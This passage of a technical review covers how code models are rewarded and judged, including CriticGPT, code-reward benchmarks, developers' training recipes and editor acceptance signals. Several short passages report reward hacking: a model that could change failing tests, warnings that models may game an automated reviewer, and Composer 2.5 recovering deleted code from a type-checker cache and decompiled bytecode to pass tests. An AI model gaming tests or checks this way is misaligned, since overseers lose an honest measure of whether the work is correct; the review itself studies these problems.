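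The inserted bugs favoured CriticGPT, since it had trained on bugs made in the same way. The researchers also tested natural bugs that a labeller had already found in ChatGPT's programs. On these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, compared with more than 80% on inserted bugs. The natural bugs exclude any that people had missed, so the test cannot show how well a critic finds those bugs, which matter most for this purpose. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also notes that the study reports preferences and comparisons between critiques. A preference for one critique does not show what share of a program's bugs it found.

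CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. For example, at least one of its several warnings about a short encryption program described a problem that did not exist. A labeller who believed such a warning could mark a correct program as faulty.

Pairing CriticGPT with a person reduced the number of false or trivial claims. Contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and usually kept or deleted its comments, seldom adding their own. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those by unaided people, but still contained more false or trivial claims. On natural bugs, contractors preferred these reviews to unaided ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, so adding a person did not clearly improve the preference rate.

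The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a labeller had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers. Some of this difference may arise because the critic selected which answers people re-examined, and some because incorrect critiques persuaded reviewers.

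Seeing a critique of each program did not significantly improve contractors' choices between solutions to hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair in which one passed the tests and the other failed, and they could not run either. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critiques did not help because finding working solutions had taken many samples from ChatGPT, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

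### Automated reviewers since CriticGPT

By 2025, OpenAI was using a model to review its own software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, said in a talk that the model reads every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The model performs much better when it can read the whole codebase than when it sees only the changed lines. CriticGPT, by contrast, worked on short, isolated programs.

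OpenAI's designers accepted that their AI code reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account. The summary reports that OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but a programmer may also make a harmless change in response to a mistaken comment, and the figure does not count the bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

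Invented bugs in code reviews remain a research problem. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise review comments that sound plausible but are wrong. Some of these are correct comments that were negated or attached to a different part of the code, and experts confirmed that each altered comment was false.

These reviewers check code that a model has already written, which is a different job from improving the labels that train it. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one code model on labels made with critiques and another on labels made without them, then compare the programs each writes. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They add that it might not, because if a critic regularly raises the same false objection, many labellers may repeat it.

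## Tests of reward models on programming preferences

However good the labels are, a reward model still has to reproduce them on programs that nobody has judged. Researchers check this with preference pairs that they kept out of training. The model scores both programs in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred program gets the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]$$

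Random guessing scores 50% on a pairwise test. The test takes little compute because it requires no policy training, but it only measures which of two programs the reward model scores higher. A model that scores the better program 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 higher, although the size of the gap affects how much a policy learns. Pairwise accuracy also understates the difficulty of picking the correct program from many. If each wrong program has an independent 10% chance of outscoring the correct one, the correct program wins 90% of pairs but comes first in only 35% of groups with ten wrong programs.

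Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) write in *Aletheia* that pair accuracy only weakly predicts how useful a reward model will be. They cite earlier work showing that even a perfectly accurate model can stall a policy's learning. Test sets differ in where their labels come from.

### Votes on programs that people could run

On the *BigCodeArena* website, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the site runs both programs. The user can click through the web page or game and edit the code before voting for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The site shows the results only when both programs have finished, so that speed doesn't sway the vote. In five months it collected about 14,000 conversations with ten models, some of them from 15 volunteer experts. Filtering for conversations that had at least two turns and in which code ran left 4,731 votes.

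The BigCodeReward test is built from these votes. Each item joins all the requests in a conversation and pairs them with each model's final answer. A judge has to choose answer A, answer B or a tie (which includes "both bad"), so random guessing is right a third of the time. The results apply to LLM judges rather than to trained reward models that output a score, because all 15 judges were general language models prompted to compare the answers.

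Each judge saw the code alone and then the code with its execution output. The table shows the accuracy of the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and the average change across 13 judges:

| Task | Best judge, code alone | Best judge, with output | Average change, 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 61.6% | 65.8% | +3.4 points |
| Game development | 58.8% | 68.8% | +5.4 |
| Creative coding | 67.1% | 71.6% | +2.9 |
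| Diagrams | 56.4% | 76.5% | +13.7 |
| Scientific computing | 57.4% | 63.7% | +6.9 |
| Problem solving | 52.2% | 63.1% | +6.8 |
| All tasks | 58.7% | 66.2% | +5.3 |

The averages leave out two InternVL3 models that did worse with the output. The larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The paper's figures show a larger average gain for problem solving than for web design, games or creative coding, although the paper describes the problem-solving gains as smaller.

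Even the best judge disagreed with a third of the votes. Judges saw only a screenshot of a web page as it first opened, whereas users could press its buttons. Some votes probably also reflect personal taste, and since each came from a user's own conversation, it is hard to tell how often a second person would have agreed. To predict these votes, a reward model that reads only code must also infer what the voters saw on the screen.

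### Display order in the editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers doing their own work. Its editor extension shows two completions, one above the other. Programmers press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and each acceptance counts as a vote. The extension gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users while serving more than 4.5 million suggestions, so well under 1% of suggestions led to a vote.

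Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues randomised the order, so on average neither model gained from its position, but the bias still weakens the signal. Suppose some votes go to the top completion automatically and the rest depend on merit, which favours the top completion half the time. An 86% share then implies that 72% of votes are automatic. A completion that wins 75% of the merit-based votes would win only 57% of all votes, and its fitted Bradley-Terry lead would fall from 1.1 to about 0.28.

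The real share of automatic votes may be lower. Users took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion, which Chi and colleagues see as evidence that they were not choosing by reflex. Users who chose the bottom one took nine seconds, and longer when the two completions were similar. Similarity did not slow users who chose the top one, which suggests that many of them did not compare the two closely.

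A Bradley-Terry model can estimate the advantage of the top position if it includes a constant for it. The model behind Copilot Arena's leaderboard has no such term, but randomising the order of completions protects the leaderboard from a systematic error. If a product always put the completion it ranked highest on top, a reward model trained on its logs would learn the product's existing ranking along with users' preferences.

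The votes seem to contain information that automatic tests miss. Copilot Arena's ranking of models correlated at 0.62 with a ranking from people's votes on coding chats, but at 0.1 or less with three test-based benchmarks. Each comparison covered ten models or fewer, so these correlations are rough.

### Pairs from commits, tests and inserted bugs

A few thousand votes are enough for a test but not for every language and kind of quality. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, therefore built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs and a training set of more than 350,000 from other sources. Both cover five criteria (correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security) and eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby). The pairs are not side-by-side votes, and some involve no human choice:

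| Pair | What makes one program "better" |
|---|---|
| A file before and after a commit, meaning a saved change to a project | A developer replaced the old version with the new one |
| A slow and a fast solution to a contest problem | Measured running time |
| A working program and a copy with a hand-made bug | A person inserted the bug |
| A model's answer and a copy with a synthetic bug (training set only) | An automatic procedure inserted the bug |

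Commit data comes closest to recording human preferences. For the benchmark, Paul and colleagues used only changes that a project had accepted and not reversed. Several language models had to agree that each change served a single purpose, and a model then wrote a request that both versions might answer. Developers therefore chose the newer file, but models supplied the stated reason for that choice and the request. A developer may also have changed the file because the project's needs changed, in which case the old version was not a worse answer to the original request.

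The researchers tested more than 40 existing reward models and their own, Themis-RM. The table gives accuracy for four of them:

| Model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM 70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| CodeScaler 8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| AceCodeRM 32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Themis-RM 8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

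Athene, a general reward model, had the highest average score of the existing models. CodeScaler and AceCodeRM specialise in code and were trained on test results. Paul and colleagues conclude that current models are largely unusable for judging qualities such as efficiency and security. That is fair for AceCodeRM, which did no better than chance on three criteria, but too harsh for Athene on security. Every existing model had difficulty judging speed.

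Even on correctness, most existing models did much worse on pairs from commits than on contest problems. Models that write their verdicts as text often scored below 50% overall. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of written scores, which probably produced many ties.

Themis-RM leads partly because its training commits came through the same procedure as the test commits, though from other projects and earlier years. On a different task, ranking 40 solutions to a contest problem, Themis-RM 8B and CodeScaler 8B performed almost equally well.

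### From pair accuracy to training results

Athene was the most accurate existing model on pairs, but in the ranking task, the ten programs it ranked highest included a fully correct one only 25% to 29% of the time, depending on the language. For Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, a general reward model with slightly lower pair accuracy, the figure was 90% to 91%.

Training a policy with a reward model tests the reward model more directly. Zhu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-8B on 24,000 contest-style problems from the DeepCoder dataset in separate runs, each with a different reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several programs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The table lists each reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, and the trained policy's average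 pass rate on four coding benchmarks. Before training, the policy's average pass rate was 25.0%.

| Reward | RM-Bench accuracy | Policy's pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 81.5% | 29.3% |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 72.2% | 33.2% |
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 78.8% | 35.4% |
| CodeScaler 4B | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| CodeScaler 8B | 84.1% | 38.6% |
| Unit tests | – | 37.0% |

Within the CodeScaler family, reward models with higher pair accuracy produced better policies, but this pattern did not hold across families. Skywork scored nine points higher than AceCodeRM on RM-Bench, and nearly seven points higher on the code questions alone, but produced a weaker policy. Pair accuracy is therefore a safer guide for comparing versions of one reward model than for choosing between unrelated ones.

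CodeScaler 8B also beat the unit tests, by 1.6 points with the 8B policy and 4.2 points with a 14B policy. On two datasets with automatically generated tests, its lead ranged from 0.6 to 2.2 points. CodeScaler's training labels came from tests, but Zhu and colleagues say it did better than tests because its scores are finer-grained. If every program sampled for a hard problem fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A reward model can still give the most promising attempt a higher score than the others.

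Because CodeScaler doesn't run programs, the team could add 20,000 generated problems without writing any tests. The policy's pass rate rose to 39.6%, only one point above the result with the original 24,000 problems. CodeScaler still needed good tests, because its training labels came from them. When the team trained another version on programs labelled by automatically generated tests, the resulting policy scored 11.6% on the CodeForces benchmark, compared with 16.0% for the version based on verified tests.

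These policies were also graded by tests, so the experiment shows that a learned reward can improve correctness, but not that programmers would prefer the resulting code.

### Superficial edits, comments and length

A biased reward model may judge a program differently when only its presentation changes. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested this with lists of two to five solutions to a contest problem, where exactly one solution passed every test. They trained verifiers, which are language models that write out their reasoning and then name the best program. The training lists were easy, with wrong programs that passed at most half of the tests. To test for bias, the researchers edited held-out programs, giving the wrong ones features that LLM judges favor and the correct one features that LLM judges mark down.

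The edits lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter verifier from 73.2% to 58.1% when it was trained with reasoning limited to about 4,000 tokens. Random choice would score 32%. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 83.7%. Longer reasoning cut the loss from 15 points to 4, but required over four times as much compute per training step. For a 7-billion-parameter verifier, it cut the loss only from 15 points to 10. The comparison is unusually clean because the underlying programs were the same before and after the edits.

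Paul and colleagues used pairs from the same suite to test reward models that output a score. Athene 70B got 52% to 54% right, depending on the language, and Skywork 8B got 57% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. CodeScaler 8B reached 72% to 75%, about the same as Themis-RM 8B, and Themis-RM 32B reached 81% to 83%. CodeScaler learned only from correctness labels, so training on reliable code pairs seems to protect against superficial edits even without a wider range of criteria.

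Both studies pooled the different edits, so they don't show the separate effects of length, comments and formatting. The automated judges described earlier provide some evidence about comments on code, since they chose the correct program less often when researchers restored the comments. A preference for length itself is an inference from general chat models. With Skywork on the larger set of 44,000 problems, the policy's answers became extremely long and training collapsed, but the reward scores fell rapidly during the collapse, so the policy was not getting higher rewards by writing more.

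Zhu and colleagues had a different concern about presentation, that a reward model might give a high score to plausible code that doesn't parse. They accepted only answers with a single code block and valid syntax, and gave all others zero reward. With Skywork as the reward model, adding this check and the positive reward scale described earlier raised the policy's average pass rate from 29.3% to 32.0%. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler while keeping both changes raised it to 38.6%, so most of the improvement came from the better reward model.

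### Programs with small bugs

A program that fails one test in ten can look almost identical to a correct one. Venkatkrishna and colleagues built harder lists of candidate programs, in which every wrong program passed between 70% and 90% of its tests. Their best 14B verifier chose the correct program 88.0% of the time on easy lists and 66.8% on the harder ones. The 7B verifier fell from 74.8% to 53.1%.

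Longer reasoning raised accuracy on the hard lists. A 14B verifier trained to give short explanations scored 44.2%, while the version with the longest reasoning scored 66.8%. However, accuracy on the easy lists rose by a similar amount, so the gap between easy and hard lists stayed at about 20 points. All of these verifiers were trained only on easy lists. Training on nearly correct programs is an obvious next step, but the comparison doesn't show how well it would work.

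AceCodeRM's developers counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, which teaches the reward model to accept some bugs. Zhu and colleagues used a stricter rule for CodeScaler and measured its effect by training a second version that accepted programs passing more than 70%. The policy trained with the strict version had a slightly higher average pass rate, 38.6% compared with 37.9%.

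The evidence for strict labels is weaker than that average suggests, because the results varied by benchmark. The strict version's policy scored 75.9% on MBPP's basic problems, against 71.1% for the lenient one, but did worse on the two sets of competition problems, CodeContests and CodeForces. On hard problems, where few programs pass every test, partly correct programs may still be useful examples. The experiment also did not separately measure how often each reward model missed a small bug.

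### Several criteria in one score

A reward model's single score has to combine several qualities, and the program that is best on one may not be best on another. To examine this, Paul and colleagues trained versions of Themis-RM 8B on different parts of their data. A version trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness but 58.8% on speed and 62.3% on readability. Developers who used it as a general measure of code quality would get little guidance on speed or readability.

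To fix this, the researchers named the criterion in the prompt, so that the same reward model could give a program one score for speed and another for readability. Most training examples named a single criterion, some listed all five and some named none. The model trained this way averaged 89.8%, compared with 87.9% for one trained on the same pairs without criteria. Readability improved most, from 82.1% to 86.1%. When the prompt listed all five criteria at once, the average fell to 88.2%, so most of the benefit depended on asking about one quality at a time.

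Paul and colleagues also trained a separate model for each criterion and merged the models' parameters, but the merged model averaged only 77.1%. They attribute this to the Bradley-Terry loss, which does not fix the scale of the scores. For example, a gap of 2 between two scores might mean a strong preference in the speed model and a weak one in the security model.

Naming the criteria helps much less than having pairs for every criterion. The benchmark also specifies which quality the model should judge, whereas a reward used for training has to weigh the qualities against each other.

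### Languages missing from the training pairs

To measure transfer between languages, Paul and colleagues trained Themis-RM 8B on 50,000 Python pairs and tested it on all eight languages. It scored 86.0% on Python and nearly as well on JavaScript, but only 69.8% on C++ and 69.5% on C#. They describe the differences between languages as small, which does not fit the Python-trained model's results. A version trained only on Java scored higher on C# (78.5%) but only 75.4% on Go.

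Spreading the same 50,000 pairs across all eight languages raised accuracy to 83.6% on C++ and 82.9% on C#, while Python fell by less than a point. The amount of data was equal, so the variety of languages must explain the improvement. The underlying language model had probably read plenty of C++ and C# before this training, so the loss of accuracy could be larger for a language that is new to it.

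### Programs from a different policy

As a policy improves, it writes programs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Venkatkrishna and colleagues approximated this change by training verifiers on programs from smaller models and testing them on programs from larger models in the same families. The best 14B verifier fell from 88.0% to 83.7%, and the best 7B verifier from 74.8% to 67.3%. The two test sets contain different problems, which may explain part of the drop. More importantly, switching to a larger model does not reproduce the effect of optimizing a policy against the reward model for thousands of steps.

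CodeScaler's training data addresses that situation more directly. Zhu and colleagues took its preference pairs from programs that an 8B policy wrote throughout a reinforcement-learning run with unit tests, so the pairs include both early and late attempts. CodeScaler scored the correct program higher in 87.9% of pairs from records of the 8B policy's training, but it may have been trained on some of those programs. The 14B policy provides a fairer check because none of the training pairs came from it, and it gained more from CodeScaler than the 8B policy did. Zhu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on programs from a single stage of the run, so it is unclear how much the mixture of early and late attempts contributed.

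## Developers' published recipes: human preference beside unit tests

Developers' technical reports seldom isolate the effect of one reward, because a new model usually differs from the last in data, size and training methods. But they are a useful record of what developers chose to reward besides test results.

### Rewards from test results alone

The simplest recipes use no human judgements of programs. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a program a return of −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. They subtracted the return of a baseline program, which the policy wrote by always picking its most likely next token. A crashing program therefore scored +0.4 if the baseline did not compile, so the policy could learn from imperfect attempts at problems it could not yet solve. A second model, the critic, learned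 to predict which of the four outcomes a program would get, and its predictions at each token set how heavily that token counted in the update. Their 770-million-parameter model solved 2.69% of APPS problems in one attempt, compared with 1.82% for a fine-tuned model almost eight times as large.

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave the policy up to three attempts at each problem. If an attempt failed any of a small set of public tests, the policy saw the error messages before trying again. The final program earned +1 if it passed all the public tests and a hidden private set, and −1 otherwise. Each response without valid code reduced the reward by a further 0.2. The hidden tests were there to stop the policy from succeeding by copying expected outputs from the error messages. Training with PPO and a KL penalty raised the solve rate of Llama 3.1 70B on CodeContests from 27.5%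 to 40.1%. The trained model repaired far fewer programs when the researchers gave it error messages from an unrelated problem, which suggests that it had learned to use the feedback. However, Meta had already trained the starting model on human preferences, which Gehring and colleagues describe as the usual way to teach a model to work out what a user wants.

### Answers that annotators choose and then edit

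*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes that earlier training. Meta combined human annotators, tests and LLM judges to improve the code written by Llama 3, its family of general-purpose open models.

Annotators saw answers from two models and picked the better one, marking it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta also encouraged them to improve the chosen answer by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore have three answers, ranked edited, chosen, rejected, which gives three preference pairs instead of one.

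The value of the extra pairs depends on what the annotator notices. Suppose she prefers the one-line program B from the running example because it is correct, then adds a comment to explain it. The ranking, from best to worst, is edited B, B, A, and the reward model is trained on a program that is both correct and readable, unlike either original. If she instead prefers A because she can follow it, and tidies a comment without noticing the bug, the ranking is edited A, A, B. Two of the three pairs then place a faulty program above the correct one.

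Meta trained only on pairs with one of the two stronger grades and discarded pairs of similar answers. This should remove many nearly random labels. It may also remove useful pairs, because two programs that differ by one subtle bug look equally good to an annotator who misses it.

Meta then used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 new answers to each prompt, fine-tuned the policy on the chosen answers, and applied DPO to the most recent comparisons. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so training can reduce it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. To prevent this, Meta added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2.

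In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, coding made up 6.93% of the human comparisons. To give annotators better programs to judge, Meta trained a separate code expert on a further trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. But most of the code-specific effort the paper describes went into model-generated data, with over 2.7 million examples for supervised fine-tuning.

About a million of these examples used execution feedback. Llama 3 wrote a solution and unit tests for it, and software checked the syntax and ran the tests. If anything failed, the model revised its work, and Meta kept only the dialogues that eventually passed. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Training the largest model on its own output without this feedback had not helped and could even make it worse. One weakness of the check is that the model could respond to a failed test by changing the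 test.

Tests were less useful for the answers that the reward model had chosen. These often mixed code with prose, and some users had asked for pseudo-code or for a change to a small part of a larger program, which may not run on its own. Meta therefore had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade each answer pass or fail on correctness and on style, and kept only answers that passed both. Benchmark results fell at first because the filter had removed too many hard prompts. Meta reversed the drop by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

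### Preference data without people

Some developers use the word "preference" for rankings that no person made. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, collected what it called preference data for code from compilers and test cases. According to *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), some prompts had too few tests for a pass to reliably mean that a program was correct, so the company trained a reward model on the results rather than using them directly as the reward. It then used the model's scores in reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 40,000 code and mathematics prompts.

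A reward model trained on unreliable test results could improve on them, plausibly because it learns from many problems at once. Suppose programs that end, like A, by turning a sorted list into a set fail on seven problems out of ten, and the tests for the other three contain no input that exposes the fault. The raw signal gives such programs full reward on those three. A reward model trained on all ten can learn that this ending is usually wrong and score it low on all of them. It would learn nothing about a fault that none of the tests catch.

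Zhu, Guo and colleagues compared the two rewards on their own sets of LeetCode problems in English and Chinese. They report that the reward model clearly did better, but they show the result only in a chart, with no numbers in the text. CodeScaler's later lead over unit tests makes the finding more credible. But both experiments concern correctness, so neither supports the DeepSeek team's further claim that this reward optimises for human preference.

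Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), working mostly at Huawei, ranked programs in *PanGu-Coder2* first by test results and then by which model wrote them. They had the model in training, which they call the student, and teacher models answer about 68,000 programming problems. They sorted the programs into four classes, depending on whether a program failed to compile, crashed, passed some tests or passed all of them. The program in the better class ranked higher, and if both were in the same class, the teacher's program ranked higher. The team discarded problems on which the student had done better than the teacher.

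Let $r_T$ and $r_S$ be the scores of the teacher's and student's programs, and let $p_T$ and $p_S$ be the average log probability per token that the policy gives them. The ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{r_T > r_S} (r_T - r_S)\,\min(0,\; p_T - p_S)$$

The first term is zero when the policy assigns the teacher's program at least as high a per-token probability as the student's. Otherwise, it grows with both the difference in score and the shortfall in probability. A second term trains the policy to reproduce the teacher's program, as in supervised fine-tuning.

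The rule for ties depends on who wrote each program, not on the programs themselves. If A and B both pass a weak set of tests and the teacher wrote A, the policy learns to prefer A. Shen and colleagues describe their feedback as combining tests and human preferences, and they allow for human experts as teachers, but the answers they collected came from models.

The table compares the resulting model with StarCoder, the 15-billion-parameter model it started from, and with WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder trained by supervised fine-tuning without the ranking loss. CoderEval consists of 230 functions from open-source projects.

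| Model | HumanEval | CoderEval | LeetCode problems solved, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 32.9% | 37.8% | 33 |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 33.5% | 58 |
| PanGu-Coder2 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 72 |

PanGu-Coder2 solved nearly twice as many HumanEval problems as StarCoder but only one more CoderEval function. It solved four more HumanEval problems than WizardCoder. The two models had different training data, and the team did not train a version without the ranking loss, so imitation of the teachers could account for most of the improvement.

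### Rewards for style and conduct

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues still listed coding style and readability as promising rewards for future research. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes using such rewards in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Composer 2 is a coding agent, meaning it works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor started with Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in its editor.

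The reward for each attempt depended on whether the code was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for misusing tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also watched for bad habits during training and added rewards to correct some of them. For example, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal, neither of which necessarily makes a program fail its tests.

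Adding small rewards for conduct to a large one for correctness creates a problem in standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose four attempts at a task earn 0, 0, 1 and 1 because two fail and two pass. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Now suppose all four pass and differ only in a style reward, earning 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.02. The mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are the same as before. A trivial difference in style would change the policy as much as the difference between working and broken code. Cursor avoided this by leaving out the division, so the advantages in the second group would be ±0.01.

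Developers also care how long they have to wait. Cursor subtracted a penalty based on a measure of effort $x$, which combined the number of tokens, tool calls and turns:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The constants $k$ and $q$ control how quickly the curve flattens. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, the first three units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty, while three more units after the first 99 add about 0.3. The penalty therefore pushes the policy more strongly to be quick on an easy task than to cut short a long one. According to Cursor, the penalty also taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel.

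### Hints at the point of the mistake

A single reward is even less informative for an agent than for a short function, because one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that does not exist and then recovers, the mistake barely affects its final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a remedy similar to the self-distillation method in which a copy of the policy reads a hint. Cursor selects a message where the model could have behaved better and inserts a short hint there. For the missing tool, the hint lists the available tools. Training moves the policy toward the hinted copy for that message only, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. Cursor also used hints for coding style and communication.

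It is unclear whether people or models write the hints. Cursor says only that "we construct a short hint describing the desired improvement". *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI, attributes the feedback to the team, which does not settle the question. Software could produce the list of tools on its own, but a hint about a confusing explanation requires a person or model to recognise the confusion, and doing this by hand throughout a large training run would be expensive. Automated hints are therefore more likely, so Composer 2.5 is not confirmed evidence of written human feedback. People at Cursor presumably decided which behaviours to discourage, even if they wrote none of the hints.

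### Where tests fall short

These recipes give several reasons to reward more than test results. One is that real requests leave many details unspecified. In CursorBench, a benchmark Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents, the median request is 390 characters long and the median code change is 181 lines. In the public benchmarks Cursor examined, the medians are 1,185 to 3,055 characters and 7 to 10 lines. Such short requests for so much code usually allow several acceptable designs, and a fixed set of tests may reject some of them.

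Another reason is scope, since a user who asks how a function works may not want it changed. Cursor has a separate evaluation for whether its model edits code when it should only answer, and others for code quality, ambiguous requests and how the model responds when a user interrupts it. Tests written for one finished program would not measure most of this.

Explanations and documentation are difficult to test too. Meta checked them indirectly by having Llama 3 write an explanation of a program, try to reconstruct the program from the explanation alone, and judge how close the result was to the original. This produced about 1.2 million synthetic dialogues. The check favors complete explanations, but a beginner might still find them unreadable.

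All of this supports a broader reward, but that reward does not have to come from people. Meta's filter used an LLM to judge style, and Cursor wrote rubrics for its evaluations. The better argument for human labels is that someone has to find out what users want before a model can be trained or prompted to judge it. A rubric written by Cursor's staff reflects their idea of a good explanation, which may differ from users' ideas.

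### Noise, cost and exploitation

Human annotators often disagree about which response is better. In *TaP* (2025), which covers general prompts and not code, they agreed on close to 80% of 300 pairs. If every pair has a better answer and each annotator independently picks it with probability $a$, two annotators agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. An agreement rate of 0.8 then gives $a \approx 0.89$, so about one label in nine would be wrong. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste. If so, fewer labels are wrong, but a single reward suits fewer people.

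Language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of the same pairs. That makes them more consistent than people, but not necessarily more accurate, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Meta's reward model and its Llama-based judge, by contrast, often disagreed about which training examples were good, and Meta found that accepting examples approved by either one recovered the most good examples.

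The clearest objection to human annotation of code is its cost. Meta acknowledged that intensive human annotation could in theory fix Llama 3's faults in coding, but it turned to synthetic data as a cheaper supplement that was not limited by annotators' expertise. Coding comparisons also averaged 1,621 tokens per example, compared with 1,042 overall, and an annotator has to read all of that and understand the program.

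A policy can also exploit a learned reward by finding features that score well without being useful, and it can exploit tests in the same way. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete features from working codebases, then rewarded the model for rebuilding them so that the original tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Cursor discovered these workarounds through automated monitoring. A person who compared only the finished programs might have missed them, because the recovered code would look normal.

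Noise and cost therefore count against human labels more clearly than exploitation does.

### Missing counts, instructions and comparisons

An outsider would need to know how many labels the developer collected to judge how much human preference contributed to any of these models. Meta reports that 6.93% of its comparisons concern code but does not give the total, so that share could represent a few thousand judgements or many times more. The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not explain whether people, models or fixed rules produce the style and communication scores. DeepLearning.AI's summary of Composer 2.5 lists additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

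Annotators' instructions matter almost as much, because an annotator told to reward working code and one told to reward clear code could rank the same two responses in opposite orders. Meta describes the four grades of preference but does not explain, in its account of how it collected them, whether annotators ran the code or how they should weigh a bug against poor style. Some developers disclose more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a general reward model, names many of the language models that labelled its data and includes their full prompts, with guidelines adapted from those given to human annotators.

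The most serious omission is a controlled comparison of models trained with and without human preference labels. DeepSeek compared two rewards, but both came from test results. Meta's description of its code training includes no version of Llama 3 trained without human comparisons of code. Cursor's main results cover accuracy, token use and cost, so they don't show whether the style rewards made people like the style more. It would be useful to train the same model with and without the human labels, keeping everything else fixed, and have developers compare the programs without knowing which model wrote them.

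The weights on different rewards are also unpublished. Cursor does not say how much style counts relative to correctness in Composer 2, or whether it uses a gate of the kind Masud and colleagues recommend.

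## Inline code suggestions: acceptance and dismissal as training signals

Editors that suggest code while a programmer types can collect more reactions than any company could pay labellers to provide. Cursor's suggestion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company learns whether users accept the suggestions it displays. Companies like this can also run A/B experiments, which give them the controlled comparisons that most developers' reports lack. But a programmer who presses a key to accept a suggestion is trying to get on with her work, not grading the code, so developers have to decide what reward to assign to the keypress.

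### What the editor records

GitHub Copilot often displays a suggestion as "ghost text", which is grey text at the cursor. Users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, press Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it, and they can also accept only the next word or line. Or they do neither and carry on typing. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, lists the measures it derives from these events in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026):

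| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Shown | Suggestions displayed per user |
| Accepted | Suggestions accepted per user |
| Dismissed | Suggestions explicitly dismissed per user |
| Ignored | Suggestions neither accepted nor dismissed per user |
| Accepted and retained characters | Characters per user accepted and not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes |
| Recurring engagement | Share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days |

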